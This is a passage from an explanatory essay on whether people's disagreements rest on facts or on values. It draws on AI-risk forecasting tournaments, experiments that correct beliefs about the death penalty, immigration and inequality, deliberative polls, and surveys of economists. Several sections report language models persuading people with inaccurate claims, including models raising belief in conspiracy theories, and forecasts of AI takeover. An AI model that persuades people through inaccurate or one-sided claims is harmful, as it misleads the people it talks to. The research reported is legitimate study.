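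Other disputes could have much better cruxes. Suppose Ann puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and Ben puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Ann thinks the boom has a 1% chance of happening and Ben thinks it has a 44% chance. Once they see whether it happens, they will almost completely agree.

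The participants found no question like this, because they often disagreed about what an event would mean as well as whether it would happen. For example, they forecast whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Learning the answer can be expected to push the two groups further apart.

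The sceptics' low initial forecasts also limited how much any question could change their views. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. And the answers would be known by 2030, which leaves 70 years in which the catastrophe might still happen.

The 5% figure is for one question, and the answers to several questions together might have a larger effect. The researchers did not ask the participants how they would respond to combinations of events. Better cruxes may also exist, and the researchers invited readers to suggest some.

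The forecasts behind these calculations were also unstable. One question was whether AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of the chance of a catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar version, their median was 17%, which was lower than their forecast for a catastrophe if it didn't happen. The participants also seemed to misjudge what would change their forecasts. The concerned group had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, but the policy response to AI was the most common reason its members gave for lowering their forecasts.

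### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median forecast of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
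|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few tasks would be the hardest to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

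This agreement is limited because it concerns a set of outcomes that includes both a poor but surviving world and an empty one. The groups remained far apart on extinction itself. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Timing also matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade. The participants themselves had little confidence in forecasts about the distant future, and nobody has shown they can make such forecasts well.

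### Different ideas of good evidence

The groups also reasoned differently. One concerned participant explained that sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people do the same with everything that must go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance, either method gives about 3%, which is the sceptic's estimate of the chance of extinction and the concerned person's estimate of the chance of survival.

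Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and often started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the groups began with different priors and got little new evidence from talking, so their continued disagreement may not be surprising. Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement only between people who share a prior.

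Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project questioned this account. One thought it was too early to call this a difference in worldview, since the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI. Another pointed out that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, so they need more theory whatever their general outlook.

A third reader argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not a good one. The strength of this point depends on whether people with good short-term records also judge distant risks well, which is not known. The tournament's results give no sign that accurate forecasters favour either side, and superforecasters have done badly at forecasting AI in particular.

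### A dispute about probabilities

The disagreements that remained between the two groups in these studies were all about forecasts. Participants estimated how likely a catastrophe was, but the researchers didn't measure how bad participants thought it would be or what they would give up to prevent it. The results show that a disagreement in belief can persist through eight weeks of serious discussion between capable people who understand each other's arguments, but they are not evidence that the two groups had different values.

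Some remarks suggest their attitudes were closer than their forecasts. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. If people think a 1% risk already justifies drastic action, it makes little practical difference whether they estimate the risk at 1% or 25%. But these remarks come from a few participants, and others may have felt differently.

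Values might also have affected the forecasts indirectly. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that social pressures or motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they want, may have kept the groups from agreeing, but their study wasn't designed to test this.

### Sorting arguments into facts, causes and values

Another way to find out whether people differ over values is to examine the premises of their arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, does this with interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Several language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, and labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

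The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers and asked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. So in most pairs on jobs and relationships, the optimist and the pessimist could both have been right.

When speakers did disagree about existential risk or jobs, it was mainly because their forecasts and beliefs about causes differed. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

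Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI and human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion service Replika, cites measured reductions in loneliness among its users. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people were hoping for. More data on loneliness would not settle that question. Their disagreement is more likely to be fundamental than any in the forecasting studies, although this comparison uses only what each of them said in interviews, and a conversation between them might have changed either one's view.

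Some disputes mixed beliefs and values. OpenAI head Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. Evidence could help settle both questions. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the instability it would bring.

This method may miss some disagreements about values, because people often don't state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements from the rest of the argument, compared with about 9% of the factual claims. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues also stress that they analysed the reasons speakers gave, which may not be the speakers' actual reasons for their views.

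The topic also affects how much people disagree about values. People who argue about whether AI will kill everyone are bound to talk mostly about forecasts and causes, since almost nobody thinks that outcome would be good. They might disagree much more about values if they were asked how many years of medical progress they would give up to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

### Whether language models know their own cruxes

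If people struggle to find the questions that divide them, an AI system might help by listing its own cruxes. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had language models forecast the same event many times and compared the reasoning in each pair of forecasts. They counted a question as a crux if the two forecasts answered it differently and a different answer might have changed the conclusion. For example, if every forecast assumed that an airline was short of cash, its cash position was not a crux, however important it was.

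The researchers used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive. The actual forecasts differed partly over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the two lists, the researchers pooled them, grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again. The real lists overlapped less than the shuffled ones. Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but still missed many cruxes.

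Even a fairly good list of cruxes could do worse than a random shuffle, because the real lists would match the shuffled ones only if they were practically interchangeable. The cruxes named in advance also tended to be general, while those found by comparing forecasts were often small facts. In the Metaculus test, the model naming cruxes was given only the question, whereas the forecasts drew on web searches. Missing information can't explain the result for the basketball games, where the model was given all the scouting reports behind the forecasts. Most of the models were small, and larger ones might do better.

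Reber and colleagues also cite CruxBench, a test that scores the cruxes a model names by how far the answers to those cruxes move a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline using a randomly chosen moment.

If Ann and Ben want to use an AI system to find out what a forecast about their road depends on, they should probably have it make the forecast many times and look for where its answers differ. This would show what the system is unsure about. But Ann and Ben may be unsure about something else, or may disagree about a point on which the system always gives the same answer.

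## Experiments that supply facts and measure attitudes

People often misjudge what would change their minds, as the concerned forecasters did when they expected new AI policies to make little difference. Researchers can give people facts and measure whether their opinions change, instead of asking them for their cruxes. They have mostly done this with political issues on which many people hold false beliefs that official statistics can correct.

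### Correcting a belief for half the participants

In what economists call an information-provision experiment, researchers might test whether residents oppose a lower speed limit because they underestimate how many lives it would save. They ask everyone to estimate the number, then tell a randomly chosen half the correct figure. Afterward, they ask everyone for a new estimate and whether they support the limit. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be otherwise alike, so a large difference in support almost certainly comes from the information.

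If neither the estimates nor the support changes, participants may have ignored the figure. If both change, some people's attitudes probably depended on their false belief. The result most relevant to values is that estimates change but support does not. This suggests that people's attitudes did not depend on the mistake, so correcting it would not end their disagreement.

This result could have other causes. Participants may repeat the official figure without believing it. The correction may be too small to matter, as it was for Ben, who valued a life at 250,000 hours and opposed the limit whether it saved 2 lives or 10. Participants may also accept the figure but not trust the county to enforce the limit. Or the figure may increase support among some people and reduce it among others, leaving the average unchanged.

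Even if people never based their views on the number of lives, they may have based them on another factual belief, such as that slow traffic harms local shops. An experiment can correct only a few such beliefs, so it cannot prove that a disagreement is fundamental.

### The death penalty

In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Furman v. Georgia* that the death penalty, as states then applied it, was unconstitutional. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in his opinion that fully informed people would find the penalty "shocking, unjust and unacceptable". Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* lists three claims that researchers have drawn from this opinion and tested: that people who know more about the death penalty support it less, that learning about it turns people against it, and that learning about it has no effect on people who support it because they think murderers deserve to die (retribution).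 Marshall therefore expected information to change the minds only of people whose support depended on what the death penalty achieves.

Many of the tests have used students. *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion* compared students in a class on the death penalty with students in another criminal justice class. Most knew little about the subject at the start, as Marshall had supposed, and the results strongly supported his claim about retributivists. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, which used 122 people from death penalty classes, gave qualified support to the claim that learning about the death penalty turns people against it. But the instructor also collected the data, so some students may have given the answers they thought the instructor wanted.

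*Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) reported nearly the opposite. Researchers gave 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly. Each student saw only one side, so the experiment doesn't show what fully informed people would think. But it does show a difficulty with Marshall's claim, because somebody has to choose what to tell people, and those who disagree about the death penalty may choose differently.

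Whether information moves retributivists may also depend on its subject. In *Executing the Innocent*, researchers told people about innocent people being sentenced to death. Support for the death penalty fell all along the scale of opinion, although many participants were probably retributivists. This makes sense, because someone who thinks that people should get what they deserve has a strong reason to care about executing the innocent, but no such reason to care whether executions deter murder. One set of facts can therefore change a person's view of the death penalty when another doesn't, even if their values stay the same.

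In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) asked 500 people in northern California about their reasons for supporting or opposing the death penalty. About 59% supported it and 31% opposed it. Most knew little about the facts, and they indicated that their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence proved wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross suggest that the attitude may come from people's image of themselves, and that people add the reasons afterwards. If so, someone whose reason was disproved would still have the others. But an attitude that people have never really examined is also poor evidence of a fundamental disagreement, because it might change on reflection.

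Gallup got a different answer in 1991, when it asked supporters to suppose that new evidence showed no deterrent effect. Nearly a third of them said they would no longer be in favour, which would cut overall support from 76% to 52%. Both surveys asked people to imagine being wrong, which is easier than admitting it, and neither tested how people respond to real evidence.

Changes in public opinion give some indirect evidence. The University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995) describes research by Phoebe Ellsworth and Samuel Gross. Support rose from 47% in 1966 to nearly three-quarters in the mid-1990s, when retribution was by far the most common reason people gave. Belief in deterrence fell as support rose, so it can't have driven the increase. Support has since dropped to 52%, its lowest in five decades, according to the Death Penalty Information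 Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025). These polls show that attitudes to the death penalty can change a great deal, but not how much of the change came from learning facts.

### Immigration

Americans greatly overestimate the share of immigrants in their country. John Sides, a political scientist, reports on the website Good Authority that in one study Americans guessed that immigrants made up 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. People who give higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect learning the correct figure to make them less hostile.

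Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven experiments over 11 years. The information changed beliefs. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who read the correct figure and by 11 points among those who guessed before seeing the correction. But the information had no consistent effect on whether people wanted more or less immigration.

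A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues covers four of the experiments and shows that relying on just one could have been misleading. They measured attitudes from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who saw a correction averaged 3.74 and people who only guessed averaged 3.51, as if the facts had made people less welcoming. In 2008, the facts seemed to have the opposite effect, since people who read the correct figure averaged 3.53 and those who guessed averaged 3.83. Two larger experiments in 2010 together gave a difference of only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The effect was also no larger among people whose guesses had been furthest from the truth. The researchers suggest that people may dislike immigration first and then guess a high number because it fits their attitude.

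Another explanation is that the researchers corrected the wrong fact. People may care less about how many immigrants there are than about what those immigrants are like. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal therefore gave half of a sample of 1,193 Americans five facts: the share of the population who were immigrants, the share who were undocumented, and immigrants' rates of unemployment, imprisonment and inability to speak English.

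Beliefs about immigrants became more favourable by 0.28 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Views on immigration policy moved by only 0.05, too little to distinguish from no effect. People who saw the facts were no more likely to sign a real petition for more green cards. In a second experiment with 802 people, policy views moved by 0.06 at first and 0.12 a month later. Only the later effect was statistically significant, and the two figures are too close to show that the effect grew.

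These averages combine two parties that responded differently. Across both experiments, Republicans' policy views did become significantly more favourable, and they moved more than Democrats' views, which were more favourable from the start. The information therefore brought the parties slightly closer together, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply rejected facts that didn't suit their side.

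Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, suggest that some people who learn that immigrants behave better than expected "move the goalposts" by demanding still better behaviour. They asked Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, a welfare benefit, and what share should be allowed to. They then told half of the respondents the true figure, 15%. Among people who had guessed too high, beliefs moved towards the truth but support for immigration did not change.

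Rovelo and colleagues report that, among the experiment's 962 participants, the correction had no clear effect on how many immigrants people thought should be allowed to receive food stamps. The evidence that people changed their standard in response to the correction comes from those who had overestimated the most. In that group, people who saw the correction put the acceptable share at about 34%, compared with 43% for those who did not. The researchers had not planned to analyse this group separately, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions.

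The lower figure could also come from people whose standards did not change. Someone who thinks that every immigrant in need should get food stamps would name a smaller share after learning that fewer are in need.

*Correcting Citizens' Misperceptions about non-Western Immigrants* (Jørgensen and Osmundsen, 2020) reports a similar result from a large sample of Danes. People who learned the true number of non-Western immigrants, or their true crime or welfare rate, corrected their beliefs but interpreted the new figures selectively and kept their policy views.

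Explaining the law had more success. *Immigration Is Difficult* reports that many people don't know how hard it is to immigrate to the United States legally, and concludes that teaching them this is more promising than challenging their beliefs about immigrants' numbers or effects. This may be because many people object to immigrants who break the rules. If they assume that anyone can get in by waiting in line, learning otherwise is directly relevant to their objection.

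### Inequality and taxes

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave some participants much more information. These participants could look up their place in the American income distribution and see what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally. They also saw that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and that only the largest 0.1% of estates paid the estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth. The table compares people who saw this material with those who did not, among the roughly 3,700 who finished the survey.

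| | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Call inequality a very serious problem | 28% | 39% |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | 31.1% |
| Want a higher tax on incomes above $1 million | 74% | 79% |
| Want a higher estate tax | 17% | 53% |

The information made people much more worried about inequality but hardly changed their views on what to do about it, except on the estate tax. It changed their preferred tax rate by less than a tenth of the difference between liberals and conservatives.

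The estate tax experiment shows that facts can change attitudes. Support tripled, and the effect was virtually unchanged a month later. But part of the increase came from the presentation. When the researchers gave people the same facts without any emotional content, support rose by only half.

Distrust of government seems to explain part of the weak response on other policies. About 89% of participants agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked some people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. These questions lowered trust in government without changing views about the extent of inequality, and support fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which involves no direct payment from the government. Some people who want less inequality may therefore oppose higher taxes because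 they expect politicians to waste the money. That is a disagreement in belief, but researchers who measured only concern about inequality and support for taxes could easily mistake it for a difference in values.

One weakness of the main experiment is that 20% of those assigned to the long information session dropped out, compared with 9% of the others. Among people who finished, the two groups were similar on nearly everything the researchers measured, which makes the uneven dropout less worrying.

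Hoy, Page and colleagues (2025), in *Political Polarization, Wage Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution*, surveyed more than 9,000 people in six rich countries. Americans thought the head of a large company earned 18 times as much as an average full-time worker and wanted the ratio to be 5. The true ratio was 269. Learning figures like this made almost no difference to most people's views on redistribution, even though the pay gap was much further from their ideal than they had thought.

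The exception was the far right, whose support for a tax increase to pay for poor children's education rose by about 16 percentage points, from roughly 26%. Most of the 100 experts surveyed beforehand had predicted that this group would respond least. Like the result for Republicans and immigration, this gives reason not to assume that people with strong views ignore facts.

Reviews of this research find that such effects are unusual. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 185 results from 59 studies. Information about inequality had no significant effect on support for redistribution in 63% of the results, raised it in 23% and lowered it in 14%. The review also found no effect on polarisation in 78% of cases, so it is unlikely that large shifts in opposite directions usually cancel out. Small studies can miss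 real effects, but *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* found a similar pattern when it combined the effect sizes from 84 treatments. On average, information had a sizeable effect on concern about inequality but a rather small one on demand for redistribution.

The same analysis shows that accurate information can move people's views in opposite directions. Telling people where they stood in the income distribution increased support for redistribution among those who had overestimated their position and reduced it among those who had underestimated it. Both effects were small, but they are consistent with people basing their views partly on self-interest.

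Blesse and colleagues also ran their own experiment on about 3,000 Germans, telling some of them that information about inequality usually fails to change support for redistribution. The share who thought "no effect" was the most common result rose from 46% to 63%, but support for government information campaigns did not change. When the researchers asked why an informed public matters, about 40% said that information is essential to democracy, a reason that doesn't depend on whether a campaign changes anyone's views on redistribution.

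Facts have more influence on some other subjects. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2005) found that simple facts, such as whether crime was rising or how little of the budget went to foreign aid, significantly changed Americans' political judgements. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) concluded from 20 survey experiments that people shift their views slightly in the direction of the information they receive. A single sentence in a survey may be too little to show how far people's views would shift if they learned a great deal.

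### Supplying reasons as well as facts

Deliberative polls, developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, provide much more. Organisers bring together a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. In 2019, more than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend in Texas, at an event called America in One Room. A comparison group answered the same survey questions without attending.

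Opinions moved much further than in the survey experiments. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to 20%. The parties ended closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them.

The weekend combined facts, arguments and friendly contact with opponents, so nobody can say which of them changed people's minds. Participants may have learned that a policy would cost too much, a change in belief, or come to care more about people they had met. Some may have wanted to seem reasonable in front of the group. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing policy may also be more open to persuasion than those who decline. Still, such large changes suggest that many opinions people give in surveys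 are not settled values.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the effect of moral argument more directly. In a 2020 study, they assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video and had a 50-minute discussion. In the article on meat, the philosopher James Rachels starts from a principle most people already accept, that causing pain is wrong without a good enough reason. He then argues that the pleasure of eating meat is not a good enough reason for what happens on factory farms.

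Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Students who had merely learned what their teachers wanted to hear would have had no reason to change what they bought. In a second study, the researchers showed footage of factory farms to only half of the students. Both halves changed their opinions by about the same amount, so the footage was not necessary.

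The class changed some students' moral views but did not bring the students closer to agreement. If 29% of a group agree with a claim, there is a 41% chance that, of two students picked at random, one agrees and the other doesn't. If 43% agree, that chance is 49%. When good arguments move a group away from near-agreement on one answer, disagreement can increase at first, and a short study can't show whether the group would eventually agree on the other answer. The students also read an article on only one side, and a defence of eating meat might have moved them the other way.

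### Conversations with AI

Unlike a survey or a text given to everyone, an AI system can respond to each person's own reasons. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then had a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and judged over 99% of them true.

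This is encouraging evidence about disagreements over facts. People who seem unmoved by facts may never have met anyone who knew enough to respond to the specific evidence they cite. But whether the government staged an attack is a factual question, and someone who stops believing that it did may keep all the same values.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when their messages included many factual claims. A model optimised for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, far more than most surveys that provide facts. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and about 30% of the optimised model's claims were inaccurate.

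In the same year, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues reported that models could also change people's preferences between candidates in real elections. Conversations with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. The models mainly used facts and evidence, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

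These results make it hard to treat a change of mind as a sign that someone is better informed. A conversation can change an attitude by correcting a false belief, by creating one, or by mentioning only the true facts that favour one side. To tell these apart, researchers need to check the model's claims, test what people believe afterwards, and see whether the change lasts after people hear an equally good case for the other side.

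In 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It could raise belief about as much as it could lower it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but it could still argue against them.

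An accuracy rule favours the truth about conspiracy theories because few true statements support the false side. It would protect people much less in an argument about what a life is worth. A model limited to true statements could give Ben facts about the families of people killed on the road, and give Ann facts about the evenings that drivers would lose with their children. These facts might persuade Ben to raise his figure and Ann to lower hers, or might just as easily move them further apart, without giving either of them a false belief.

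## Surveys of whether able and expert people agree more about values

An experiment can supply only a few facts at a time, but a survey can include people who have spent years learning facts and arguments. If ability or knowledge made people's values more alike, people with more of either should disagree less. Researchers have gathered evidence, much of it indirect, from the general public, economists and philosophers.

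### Science knowledge and worldview

Among the general public, knowledge seems to do little to end some disagreements even about facts. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk from climate change between 0 and 10. They also tested people's knowledge of basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and their skill with numbers. One problem said that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. (It is 5 cents.)

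Other questions sorted people by worldview. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social ranks and want society to leave people alone, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective action. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. This gap was slightly wider among people who did well on the tests, but it should have been narrower if ignorance caused it. Higher scores went with a little more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and a little less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened with knowledge.

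A correlation of 0.12 means that test scores account for less than 2% of the variation in concern. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that knowledge doesn't close the gap than that knowledge widens it.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that most people have more to gain from fitting in than from being right about the climate. One person's opinion has no effect on global temperatures, but an oil worker in Oklahoma who expressed alarm about climate change might lose friends. On this account, people who reason well would be better at finding reasons to believe what their friends believe.

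The size of a risk is mostly a question of fact, so the two groups disagreed mainly about facts. The researchers also sorted people by their values before comparing them, so the results can't show whether able people have more similar values than others.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined six issues using a long-running national survey of Americans. Liberals and conservatives with more general education were further apart on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution. On climate change, the gap was wider among people who had studied more science or knew more of it, but that analysis included only 141 people. Education made no clear difference to political gaps over genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which are controversial but have not become party issues. Education therefore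 seems to go with wider gaps only on issues that already divide people by politics or religion.

One possible reason is that educated people are better at defending their side. Another is overconfidence, since earlier studies found that gaps also widen with how much people think they know.

The stem cell question was the closest to a question about values, because it asked whether the government should fund the research. Education could widen the gap on this question without anyone reasoning badly, much as a good study of the road divided Ann and Ben. Learning that some stem cells come from human embryos would probably turn people against the research only if they already believed that embryos have a right to life.

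More able people may also feel more strongly about political groups. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, a registered report using American data from 2012 and 2016, found that liberals with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility to opposing groups and more favouritism towards their own. Conservatives showed the same pattern in 2012 but not consistently in 2016. The researchers suggest that abler people are better at recognising which groups share their ideology. If so, ability brings out conflicts that less able people overlook, without changing what people care about.

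### The skin cream experiment

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people use their reasoning skills to defend their side. They gave 1,111 Americans a difficult problem. Some saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

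About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. Many people still conclude that the cream works, because the largest number is 223. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

The rest saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives when it was that the ban increased crime. Among people who scored three out of nine on a numeracy test, those whose politics suited the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people who scored seven, the gap was 45 points. The researchers concluded that skilled people did the hard calculation only when the easy answer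 was unwelcome, which they called "motivated numeracy".

The result became famous, but it was less certain than it looked. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference might have been very small. When another team reported that it had failed to replicate the finding, Kahan objected in an email, which Gelman (2018) published, that the team's sample differed in size and in its spread of numeracy and ideology.

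Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, more than twice as many as in the original study, and one of the original researchers confirmed that the sample was representative enough. They also added four topics, including immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much whether or not it did. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was if anything smaller among more numerate people.

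Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by other teams to replicate the original finding. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, later got the same result as Stagnaro and colleagues with 2,799 participants. People were more often right when the data suited them, however numerate they were. They often reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason, which may explain why skill with numbers made no difference to the bias.

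So there is good evidence for the bias, but not for the claim that ability makes it worse. Nor is the bias simply a lack of knowledge. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to judge factual claims about subjects such as energy and migration. They measured how much each person's accuracy depended on whether the correct answer suited the left or the right. This bias was distinct from people's education and political knowledge.

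Researchers may also have exaggerated how often politics divides people over science. In *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans about 17 scientific topics thought to be divisive. Democrats and Republicans mostly gave similar answers. People who reasoned better generally accepted more of the science, whatever their politics, and basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed.

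These studies give some hope that greater ability can reduce disagreement in belief. They provide little evidence about fundamental disagreement, because questions about rashes, crime and the climate have factual answers. The most divisive topics are also tied to group loyalty, so able people may disagree because they want to please different groups.

### Economists' estimates and values

Economists know far more than most people about the effects of economic policies, and a few surveys have asked them about facts and values separately. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. They asked for opinions on policy proposals and numerical estimates of the effects relevant to those proposals. They also asked about values, such as how to weigh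 efficiency against equality and how much responsibility individuals should bear for their own welfare.

The researchers then tested which answers best predicted the economists' policy views. Values predicted them better than estimates did, even though the economists' factual disagreements could easily have explained much of their disagreement about policy. Individual estimates varied widely, although the averages matched published reviews of the research.

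The minimum wage shows how values could matter more. The median labour economist thought that raising it by 10% would cut teenage employment by about 1%. Two economists who accept this estimate may still disagree about the policy. One may support it because most low-paid workers would earn more, while the other may oppose it because the people who lose their jobs may be the worst off. Like Ann and Ben with the speed limit, they disagree about how to weigh the gains against the losses, and a better estimate may not settle that.

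The survey probably overstates the role of values somewhat. Someone who says the government should redistribute more income has nearly answered whether it should expand a particular benefit. Answers about values can also depend on factual beliefs. An economist who thinks high taxes badly damage growth may sound less committed to equality than one who thinks they are harmless. If the economists' factual estimates were careless guesses, they would predict policy views poorly even if the economists' real beliefs about the facts mattered a lot.

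The economists were also overconfident. Each gave a range that he or she was 95% sure contained the true figure, but the estimates differed too much for so many narrow ranges to be right, according to *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), an earlier version of the article. Those with unusual estimates tended to give wider ranges, so they were somewhat less sure.

Later surveys have found more agreement. Gordon and Dahl, in *Views Among Economists*, analysed answers from a panel of distinguished economists assembled by the University of Chicago's business school. They found broad consensus, especially on questions economists had already studied extensively, and no sign that the panel split into liberal and conservative camps.

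The Chicago panel was asked different questions from the economists in the 1998 survey, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The panel is often asked what a policy does. For example, members were asked whether rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and hardly any thought it had. Economists can agree about that and still disagree about how much to favour existing tenants over people looking for a home. The panel's record is therefore good evidence that research brings experts' beliefs together, but much weaker evidence that it does the same for their values.

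Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra Perez surveyed more than 1,400 members of the American Economic Association, using questions from earlier surveys. According to FEE, a free-market organisation, economists' agreement has grown over three decades on several subjects, including the distribution of income.

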